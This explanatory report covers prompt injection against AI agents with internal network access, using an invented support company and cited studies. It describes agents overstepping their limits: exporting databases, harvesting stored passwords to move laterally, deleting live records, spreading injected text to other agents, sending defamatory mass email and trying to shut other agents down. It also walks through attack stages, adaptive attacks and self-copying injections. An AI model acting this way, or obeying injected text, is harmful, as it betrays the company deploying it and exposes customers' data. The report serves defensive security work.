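# Limiting the damage when a prompt-injected AI agent has broad access to an internal network

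## Prompt injection, agents and what they can reach

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as database queries, shell commands or email, with limited human supervision. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. This is a security problem for any company that runs an agent on its internal network, because the agent reads text from outsiders, such as customer emails and web pages, and can also connect to systems those outsiders can't reach. No known method stops every injection, so much of the work of securing an agent is limiting the damage an attacker can do through it after an injection succeeds.

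Companies connect agents to internal systems because a model without tools can only write. It can draft a reply to a customer whose invoice is wrong, but it can't look up or correct the invoice. Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, *How tool use works*, says tools can connect a model to databases, file systems and internal APIs (interfaces that programs use to call one another). Cloudflare's *Secure private networking for everyone* (2026) gives two typical cases, a programmer's coding agent that queries a staging database (a test copy of the live one) and an agent inside a product that calls the company's private services. Cloudflare sells a networking product for this purpose, Mesh, so it has an interest in the trend. The analyst firm Gartner estimated that less than 5 per cent of enterprise applications had task-specific agents in 2025 and expected more than 40 per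 cent to have them in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *‘AI agents are not inherently malicious but can be relentless’*.

The access that makes these tools useful also makes them worth attacking, the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, observed in a report summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). Government agencies have been warier than vendors. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Letting an agent work on live customer records is hard to reconcile with that advice.

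### One tool call, from output to effect

Larkfield, an invented company, sells accounting software and uses an agent to answer its support tickets. The agent consists of a language model hosted by an outside vendor and an ordinary program that Larkfield runs on its own network. When a ticket arrives, the program sends the model the ticket's text and a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, what it does and what arguments it takes. One tool looks up a customer's account.

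Suppose the ticket is about a missing invoice. The model's output will probably be a short structured request with the name of the lookup tool and a customer number. At this point nothing has happened in Larkfield's systems, because the model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words. Larkfield's program takes the customer number from the request, logs in to the customer database with credentials that Larkfield gave it, runs the query and appends the result to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which produces either another request or a final answer. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps. The program can repeat them for as many tool calls as the task needs, and this loop turns a text generator into an agent.

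The database in this example receives a valid login from a known program and a well-formed query, but no information about why the model issued it. The result goes back to the model as more text, so any tool that fetches content can also bring in text written by an outsider. A shell tool greatly widens the possible effects, because its argument is itself a command, and the program will run any command that the account on that machine permits.

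### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. Early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot extracted its hidden operating instructions this way, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The attacker needs some access to the system, even if only to its chat window.

Indirect injection removes that need because the attacker puts the instructions in content that the agent will read later while working for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea when researchers mostly assumed that the user and the attacker were the same person. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and their own test applications, and noted that the text could be on a public web page, in an email or in a code repository. They argued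 that fetching such text comes close to running a stranger's program. At Larkfield, anyone who can file a support ticket can put text in front of the model, without an account on the internal network or contact with any employee.

Injected text need not look like a command. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use to get employees to hand over money or passwords. A filter that scans for suspicious phrases does poorly against a plausible business email, because catching one means detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

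### Why the model has no enforced boundary

Security engineers have met something similar before. In SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old, a web form asks for a surname and a careless program pastes the answer straight into the text of a database command. An attacker types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, where the surname should go, and the database engine executes it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, called the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. (David C is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research. The centre belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ, which withholds most of its staff's surnames.)

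His reason comes from how engineers fixed SQL injection. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database engine treats anything the attacker typed as a value, never as a command. This fix is possible because the engine handles commands and values differently.

A language model does not separate instructions from data. Larkfield's standing instructions, the customer's ticket and the results of earlier tool calls all reach it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses that sequence to compute a likely next token. Nothing in this process corresponds to the gap in the parameterised query. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in the CV asking for approval, the model may well act on it. Developers can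 label the CV as data, train the model to give such passages less weight, or try to detect the hidden sentence. These techniques make a successful attack less likely, but David C argues that they all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. He concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never get a fix like the one for SQL injection.

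Chat systems label each stretch of text with a role, such as the user's words, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that these labels can have less effect inside a model than the style of the text. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using the same passages under different role labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85 per cent as reasoning when the labels were correct, 83 per cent when the researchers removed the labels, and 85 per cent when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's words. These scores come from a single conversation, but the researchers found the same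 pattern in other models, and the degree of confusion also predicted which injections against agents would succeed.

This does not rule out a future model that can keep the roles apart. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee does, but says such a model will not always be feasible or affordable for a given use. Even then, the model would only make a successful injection less likely, whereas a parameterised query always keeps data separate from commands. David C worries about the years before such models arrive. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on databases but most had not yet adopted the fix, and he sees companies now likewise building language models into their applications before a fix is in place.

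### The confused deputy

The NCSC post instead compares prompt injection to the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges to do what he lacks the privileges to do himself. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler could write to certain files that customers could not, such as the billing records. A customer who named one of those files could get the compiler to overwrite it.

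Larkfield's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to look up any customer's account, while the author of a ticket can see only his own. If text in the ticket leads the agent to fetch a competitor's account and include it in the reply, the author has used the agent's access to get data he isn't allowed to see. ASD's ACSC describes a more damaging scenario, in which a company gives a procurement agent access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who gains control of one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted identity performed every action.

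A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy like the compiler by making it check, before it writes to a file, that the customer who named the file has the right to write there. The check works because the request has one known author. An agent's tool call has no such author, because the model generates it from everything in its input at once, including the company's instructions and the stranger's ticket, with no reliable record of which passage produced it. David C therefore described language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and recommended safeguards outside the model, in ordinary code that applies fixed rules whatever the model outputs.

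The bluntest such rule in his post, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, once the Larkfield agent had read a ticket, it could do only what the ticket's author could do. This would close the hole but remove much of the reason for having the agent. The Record noted that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

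For an agent that keeps more privileges than that, the NCSC post's rule for estimating impact is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Larkfield's agent can look up any account and send email, so under this rule an attacker can read every customer's account and email the contents anywhere. Limiting lookups to the ticket author's account reduces the estimated impact if the lookup program, which the model cannot alter, enforces the limit, but not if the limit is only written in the agent's instructions, which an injection may override.

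The rule gives the size of a loss but not its likelihood, which also matters. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Even so, its design advice is close to the NCSC's. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customer to deceive the employee eventually, so the refund system caps the amount.

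### Reach, authority and blast radius

To apply the NCSC's rule, a company has to know what its agent's tools can get at, and that depends on two separate things. Reach is the set of systems to which the agent can open a network connection. Authority is what the agent's credentials allow it to read or change on the systems it reaches. Cloudflare assigns the two to different parts of its own design: the network enforces what an agent can reach, and an MCP server enforces what it can do there. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard by which agents connect to tools and data sources.)

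An agent can have reach without authority, or the reverse. Suppose that Larkfield's agent can connect to the payroll server but has no account on it. The agent has reach without authority, because it can't log in. An attacker could still use the connection by finding a payroll password elsewhere or exploiting a flaw in the server's software that doesn't require a login. Now suppose that the agent's configuration contains an administrator's password for the backup server, left over from installation, but a firewall blocks all traffic between the two machines. The agent has authority without reach. The password could still be used if somebody relaxed the firewall or an attacker copied it to a machine that can connect to the backup server.

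Both examples show why a list of the agent's official permissions understates the danger. A fuller measure is the blast radius, which is everything an attacker could read, change or take over through the agent, including systems opened with credentials found along the way. If an engineer once pasted the password of Larkfield's build server into a support ticket, and the agent can read old tickets and connect to that server, then the server is within the agent's blast radius, even though nobody granted the agent access to it. Moving this way from the first compromised system to others in the same organisation is called lateral movement.

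A policy bug, which is an access rule or configuration that permits more than its author intended, can also increase the blast radius without an attacker. ASD's ACSC mentions a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. At Larkfield, an administrator might write a firewall rule to let the agent connect to one database, but accidentally cover the whole block of network addresses around it. The agent would keep answering tickets as before, so nothing would prompt anyone to check the rule.

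Scoping, brokering and segmentation limit different parts of an agent's blast radius. Scoping gives the agent its own identity and only the rights its task needs, for as long as the task lasts. Brokering passes the agent's requests through a separate service, which holds the credentials and carries out only those requests that fixed rules allow. Segmentation divides the network so that each system can connect only to listed destinations, so a stolen password can be used in fewer places.

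## How one injection or one faulty rule spreads through a network

Security teams often describe a break-in as a kill chain, a sequence of stages from the attacker's first foothold to the theft or damage. The attacker usually has to complete several stages, so a defender who can't prevent the first can still stop the attack at a later one. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to prompt injection. It defines promptware as injected text that behaves like malware, and divides a promptware attack into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement, and actions on objective. Real attacks can skip or merge stages.

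### The stages within one agent

Initial access is the injection itself, which requires an agent that reads something an outsider can write. Larkfield can't remove that condition, because answering tickets is the agent's job. It could have a second model, without tools, read each ticket first and pass on only a customer number and complaint category, but the agent then couldn't answer unusual questions. Brodt and colleagues class this kind of separation as prevention, whereas most other defences only lower the odds of injection, but they also rate the loss of usability as high.

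Privilege escalation here means getting the model to do something that its training or instructions tell it to refuse, which security researchers call jailbreaking. No computer account gains any rights. The attacker can skip this stage if the agent already does what the attacker wants as part of its normal work. Larkfield's agent looks up accounts and sends emails all day, so it may not refuse a request to look up one more account and email the result. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore stops only attacks that ask for something recognisably harmful.

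Reconnaissance comes before the break-in in an ordinary intrusion, but injected text can make the model do it afterwards, by reporting which files, tools and other agents are available and choosing the next step accordingly. Larkfield's program makes this easy because it sends the model a list of tools with every ticket. Brodt and colleagues found no defence aimed at this stage. Listing only the tools each ticket needs would leave less to discover, though an attacker who already knows the product can skip reconnaissance.

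Persistence means the injected text outlasts the conversation it arrived in. It may sit in a mailbox or document store and come back whenever a search retrieves it. It may also enter the agent's long-term memory, which the program adds to every later conversation, whatever the subject. At Larkfield, a closed ticket could return months later when the agent searches for similar complaints. If the agent has no long-term memory and can search only the current customer's tickets, the text can return only when the attacker writes in again.

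Command and control lets the attacker change the instructions later. It requires persistence and a way for the agent to fetch new text from the attacker, typically over the internet. An allowlist, which restricts the agent to approved outbound destinations, blocks the internet route. This would only partly help at Larkfield, because an attacker whose instructions were already in the agent's memory could send new ones by filing another ticket.

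Actions on objective are the theft or damage itself, and the agent's permissions limit how bad they can be. Brodt and colleagues cite Simon Willison's three preconditions for data theft: the agent reads untrusted text, can access sensitive data, and can communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them stops this kind of theft. The most serious outcome is that the agent runs the attacker's code, because that code can begin an ordinary intrusion that no longer depends on the model.

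Brodt and colleagues traced these stages through 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 got past three stages. By the paper's table, 22 of the 36 reached four or five stages (its abstract says at least 21), and none went further. Only two achieved command and control through prompts alone. None of the 2023 cases involved lateral movement, but three of the 12 from 2024 did, as did eight of the 21 after that. The researchers chose prominent cases, so the counts are good evidence of what attackers can do, but not of how often they do it.

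### Authority the agent already has

Lateral movement can happen through the agent's existing authority, through credentials the agent finds, or through text that other agents read.

Existing authority is the simplest of these, since the attacker needs only the access the company has already given the agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a test on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI assistants. After taking control of an agent inside a network, the testers told it in plain language to query an internal database. The agent connected and exported sensitive tables. In further rounds of conversation, the testers showed that an attacker could use it to map the network and find more valuable systems. A firewall at the edge of the company's network does little to stop this, because the connections start inside.

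Patching does little either. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) considers an assistant that serves a company's developers under a company-wide login, with access to source code and internal services. An attacker who takes over one developer's account can ask the assistant for material that the developer could never have opened. The assistant works as designed, and the attacker exploits no software flaw. Removing the assistant's excess authority would limit the damage. If it could open only what the person asking can open, the attacker would gain nothing extra by using it.

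The same reasoning applies when one agent hands part of its task to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if every agent passes on only a subset of its own permissions, and a ceiling on cumulative damage never rises along the chain, then a compromised agent can affect only resources that its parent could affect. The proof is by induction, since no handover adds a resource and so no agent down the chain can affect anything that the first agent could not. This bounds the damage from a compromised sub-agent, provided that ordinary code outside the model enforces the limits. The bound covers only the authority that agents hand down, so a sub-agent that has its own login or comes across a password can exceed it.

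### Credentials found along the way

An injection leads the agent to search the ticket store for passwords. The agent finds the build-server password that an engineer pasted into an old Larkfield ticket and uses it to log in. Build servers commonly hold the keys used to install new software on a company's live machines, so the agent can now get into those machines too, and each of them may hold credentials for something else. The agent can repeat this process and get well beyond the systems on its list of permissions.

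At each step in the loop, the agent must be able to read a working credential, connect to the system that accepts it, and log in without any further check. Removing any one of these conditions stops that step. Larkfield could change the password and delete it from the ticket, block traffic from the agent to the build server, or require an engineer's approval for each login.

Some services issue credentials on request or carry out actions for anyone who can call them, and a search for passwords left in files would miss this kind of access. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with no permission to delete a backup may still have an indirect way to get it deleted.

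In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a self-copying program around an open-weight language model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. In fifteen seven-day runs without human guidance, it took full control of 23 machines on average and copied itself to 20. It devised a separate attack for each target, so patching one flaw closed only one path. The results show that a small model can chain ordinary weaknesses together once it is inside a network. They don't measure how likely an injected support agent is to do the same, because the program was built as malware and the researchers had planted common weaknesses in the machines. Guan and colleagues list network isolation among the ways to slow such a program.

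### Text that other agents read

Suppose Larkfield adds three more agents. One issues credits on disputed invoices, one turns bug reports into code changes, and one writes a weekly summary for managers. None of them reads customers' tickets, but all three read the internal notes that the support agent attaches to tickets. If an injection gets the support agent to copy the attacker's text into a note, the text reaches all three agents without the attacker needing a password or a new connection. Any agent that follows it acts with its own permissions, so the attacker may be able to issue credits or change code, which the support agent could not do.

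Brodt and colleagues describe this as a shift from 1:1 to 1:n, meaning that one successful injection can compromise many systems instead of one. The size of *n* depends on *k*, the number of agents that read a given note, and *p*, the chance that a reader follows the text and also copies it into something that other agents read. Each compromised agent then compromises *pk* others on average. If *pk* is above 1, the attack grows until it runs out of new readers, and if it is below 1, the attack tends to die out. With three readers per note, the threshold is a *p* of one in three. A company can therefore stop an outbreak by cutting the number of readers or by letting agents exchange only fixed fields, such as an invoice number and an amount, even if its models are still vulnerable to injection.

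Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often such attacks work. They built a system of six agents to analyse company filings. An orchestrator divided up the work, and the other five retrieved documents, ran code, analysed results, checked compliance and wrote the output. They tried 14 kinds of attack, with 50 variations of each, on three models, and reported the highest of the three success rates. They counted an attempt as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. In the baseline, the agents' only protection was an instruction to reject unauthorised requests.

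| Where the attack enters | Kinds of attack | Success at baseline | Success with the best single defence | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 8.4% (sanitisation) | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 9.5% (sanitisation) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 4.5% (anomaly detection) | 3.4% |

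Tool outputs were the weakest point. Poisoned documents succeeded 48 per cent of the time, and instructions hidden in responses from outside APIs succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, but they generally start from an agent the attacker already controls, so that figure is the chance of one further step, not the whole attack. If the two steps were independent, an attacker would compromise one agent through a tool output and then a second through a message about 13 per cent of the time.

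Sanitisation passes every message through a filter that checks its format and length and looks for instructions. Signing adds a cryptographic signature to each message and a record of the agents that contributed to it. Anomaly detection flags messages that depart from the expected pattern of which agent writes to which. Privilege scoping restricts each agent to the tools of its role. It did not stop injected text from spreading between agents, where its success rate stayed at 31 per cent, but it blocked every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

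A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an injected agent can still sign its output. Paul and Nandy credit signing with stopping three of the four attacks between agents. If the fourth had kept its 28 per cent success rate, the category average would be at least 7 per cent, but they report 2.8. They also report that the overall success rate fell from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent, but their breakdown averages about 3.2. The improvement is large by either count. However, they tested 2024 models against a fixed set of attacks, and they note that an attacker who adapts to the defences may do better.

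Agents can infect one another through shared files, even without a messaging channel. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of 3 to 12 people who shared files in their ordinary work. Each person had a personal assistant with a private memory and no link to the other assistants. The researchers planted the attacker's text in one file and tracked it as assistants stored it in memory and wrote it into new files. It reached 38 per cent of assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98 per cent of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In groups of 30 with three poisoned files, it reached 60 to 100 per cent of assistants, depending on the model and the group, through chains of up to eight. Early in these outbreaks, each infected assistant infected 1.3 to 2.1 others.

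Limited contact with infected files restricted the spread more than the models' resistance did. An assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal in 69 to 100 per cent of cases, but only 18 to 55 per cent of reads involved such a file. A few widely read files caused most infections, and one of them accounted for 22 of the 30 in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory didn't end an outbreak, since the next infected file could put the text back. The main version of the attack relied on an outside service that restored the attacker's text to each new file, so an outbound allowlist would disable it, leaving only a weaker version whose text degrades as assistants paraphrase it. In testing, a classifier that checks text before it enters memory caught every infected entry from the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones.

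Developing these attacks took deliberate effort, including about 4,000 trial runs for one that spread through GPT-5.6 Luna. However, *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report by OpenAI that self-copying injections also arose during the adversarial training of its own models. These injections copied themselves into emails, files and Slack messages, but had no effect outside simulated tools.

Agents sometimes refuse to pass an attack on. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access, and let twenty researchers try to break them for two weeks. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice that would have led other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The instructions were encoded, but the agent decoded them and refused. It refused again when the researcher put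 them in an image and when he claimed special authority.

Two other attacks in the study succeeded. In one, a researcher impersonated an agent's owner and reported an invented emergency, and the agent sent defamatory claims about a fictitious person to its entire mailing list. In the other, an agent agreed to keep a set of rules in a document that a researcher could edit. The researcher later added harmful rules. The agent followed them, tried to get other agents to shut down, and shared the document with another agent unprompted. Shapira and colleagues caution that a failed attempt doesn't prove an attack impossible; several of them had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The refusals lower *p*, but a handful of cases is too few to establish by how much. A check outside the model could have stopped each successful attack, such as verifying the owner's account or preventing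 outsiders from editing a document that the agent treats as instructions.

### Faulty rules that need no attacker

A faulty rule can cause damage even without an injection, because agents make mistakes and a loose rule lets them through. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that, over a year of one organisation's internal deployments, broad permissions let small errors have large consequences. Overly narrow permissions also caused trouble because agents made decisions based on a partial view of the system, so a company can't deny all access and expect good work.

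Some policy bugs come from wildcard rules, which match every system that fits a pattern when the author meant only one. Larkfield's firewall rule, for example, covers a whole block of addresses instead of one database. A similar rule for outbound traffic might permit every address under a cloud provider's domain, including any that an attacker rents there.

Damage can also spread when several agents share an identity. If Larkfield's four agents all log in with the same account, the account needs the rights of all four, so the agent that writes summaries can also issue credits and change code. The logs record the account but not which agent used it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists shared secrets as an identity risk because a system that receives a shared password has no proof of who sent it.

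Test rules left in production are harder to notice because the agent still works. Engineers often give a new agent wide access during testing so that missing permissions don't interrupt the work, and they may forget to narrow it before launch. Suppose that Larkfield's coding agent keeps a test login that the live database also accepts. A developer asks it to delete some sample invoices, but the agent connects to the wrong database and deletes customers' real invoices, without any outsider being involved. If the test and live systems had required separate logins, the agent would have received an error instead.

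A policy can also be faulty when each rule looks right. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes agents that accumulate permissions across systems until they have combined access that nobody approved. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the point to groups of agents, whose individually plausible permissions can add up to excessive power when one agent influences another. For example, Larkfield might sensibly allow its support agent to write notes and its coding agent to read them, but together these permissions connect a stranger's ticket to the company's source code. A reviewer who checked the agents one at a time would miss this connection, so the review has to follow the path between them.

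### How a faulty rule worsens a later injection

Suppose Larkfield's support agent needs to connect to three systems: the customer database, the ticket store and the mail server. The faulty firewall rule covers 30 machines, including the customer database, so the agent can connect to 32. The rule causes no harm for months, until an injection arrives. Without the faulty rule, that injection would have exposed customers' accounts and old tickets. Now it can also lead the agent to probe 29 additional machines for weaknesses. The attacker doesn't need to know about the rule in advance, because the agent will discover the extra access during reconnaissance.

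If the build server is one of the 29, the rule also makes the password in the old ticket usable. A shared identity would similarly extend an injected support agent's authority, giving it the coding agent's rights at once, without it having to persuade the coding agent of anything. If the same faulty rule applies to all four agents, an attacker can exploit it from any of them.

Correcting the rule limits the agent to three systems again, so it can't use the password even if nobody finds the old ticket. Deleting only the password would protect the build server against that one login, but the agent could still connect to all 29 machines and try any flaw or credential it found later.

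## How often injection succeeds and what incidents have shown

How much Larkfield should spend on containment depends partly on how often injections succeed. Published success rates range from zero to almost 100 per cent because testers attack different kinds of agent and allow different numbers of tries, and only some adjust their attacks to the defence.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

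Developers usually test a defence against a fixed collection of known attacks, but a real attacker whose first ticket fails can rewrite it and file another. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations measured how much this matters. They took 12 published defences and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to beat it. In the automated attacks, a program proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. More than 500 people also tried to break some of the defences in an online competition.

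Of the 12 defences, three reword or rearrange the model's instructions, three train the model on examples of attacks, four screen text with detectors, and two depend on a hidden check that the attacker presumably doesn't know about. Two of the 12 mainly target jailbreaks, and the rest target injection.

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attackers who adapted their methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. The clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, where two of the rewording defences let through as few as 1 per cent of the fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adapted ones. Against a specially trained model, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Three of the detectors failed over 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time.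 On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

These are worst-case figures, because Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence scores. Someone who files tickets at Larkfield sees at most the reply, so the study doesn't show that nine tickets in ten would succeed there. A vendor's near-zero success rate for attacks is still weak evidence if the vendor tested only against old ones. All 12 defences try to prevent the model from being fooled or to detect when it has been. None restricts what a fooled agent can do, which is the purpose of brokering.

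### Success rates in late 2026

Newer models resist injection much better, at least in tests published by their developers and independent testers. The closest thing to a standard test is an indirect injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from Gray Swan's public tracker in late 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes earlier ones from the Claude Opus 5 system card, the document in which Anthropic published the model's test results.

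| Model | Developer | Source of the figure | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Tracker, late 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Tracker, late 2026 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | Tracker, late 2026 | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | System card, July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | System card, July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | System card, July 2026 | 16.5% |
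| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | System card, July 2026 | 20.0% |

Gray Swan has since moved to a second version of the benchmark, so the July figures may not be comparable with the later ones, but the differences within each group are large. A company that chooses Nemotron because it can run the model on its own machines would rely almost entirely on other defences.

Two newer models from the same developers fit the pattern. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models in the comparison, so resistance to injection doesn't imply resistance to misuse in general. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 97.13 per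 cent against indirect injection and 99.99 per cent against direct injection. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded.

Gray Swan also runs public contests that pay people to find attacks that work. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8 per cent of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron. The contest wasn't limited to injections, so these rates are only a rough guide to the risk for an agent like Larkfield's.

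The environment an agent works in can matter as much as its model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's extra safeguards. VentureBeat also reported that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03 per cent of the time in a coding test, or 2.09 per cent with safeguards, compared with about 31 per cent in a browser without safeguards.

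Browser agents then improved sharply. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If the true failure rate were 2.3 per cent per scenario, a test of 129 scenarios would still show no failures about one time in 20, so the result can't rule out lower rates. The test also covered only one developer's software.

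*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, uses longer office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor claims the highest published attack success rates on the leading models from every provider, and at least some success against Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the two best performers on Gray Swan's tracker. The vendor has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its tasks are closer to a company agent's work than short tests are, so the result is a reason not to assume that a score of 2 or 3 per cent applies to every workflow.

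### What repetition does to a small rate

A low success rate for injection offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

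Published figures show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for that older model after one, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares these results and those for three later models with the formula's predictions.

| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
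|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower in every row, though rounding could account for much of the gap in the last one. One reason is that some targets are harder than others. Suppose a tester attacks 100 agents once each and one attack succeeds. Every agent might have a 1 per cent chance of failing at each attempt, in which case 100 attempts on any one of them would succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time. Or one agent might always fail and the other 99 never, in which case 100 attempts on an agent chosen at random would succeed 1 per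 cent of the time, the same as a single attempt. Real agents are somewhere between these extremes, so the formula overstates the risk if each agent's odds stay fixed.

Attackers also try many versions of the same trick. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The researchers ran two automated attack tools against a small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies in new ways. At worst, the new attacks succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and in 11 against the other. The researchers think many of the 7,132 attacks were rewordings of a few tricks. A model that resists one version of a trick will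 probably resist the next, so a thousand such attempts may amount to only a handful of different attacks.

Repetition can also be more dangerous than the formula suggests, because an attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on the tenth attempt than on the first. Nasr and colleagues raised success rates from 1 or 2 per cent to above 90 per cent this way. The same group at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH later trained models with a more varied set of attacks. Off-the-shelf injections then succeeded less than half a per cent of the time, but attackers who kept rewriting theirs for about 250 tries succeeded against up to 10 per cent of 40 known weak spots. That is far better than most of the 12 older defences managed, although the models and the test were small.

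Attackers also vary in skill. In Gray Swan's November contest, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and those 1,179 averaged 133 successes each. Once someone has found a text that works, others can use it against every company that runs the same model with similar tools.

Success rates also depend on what is counted. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic allowed an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4 per cent of all attacks worked against Opus 4.5 with safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack worked could have been much higher.

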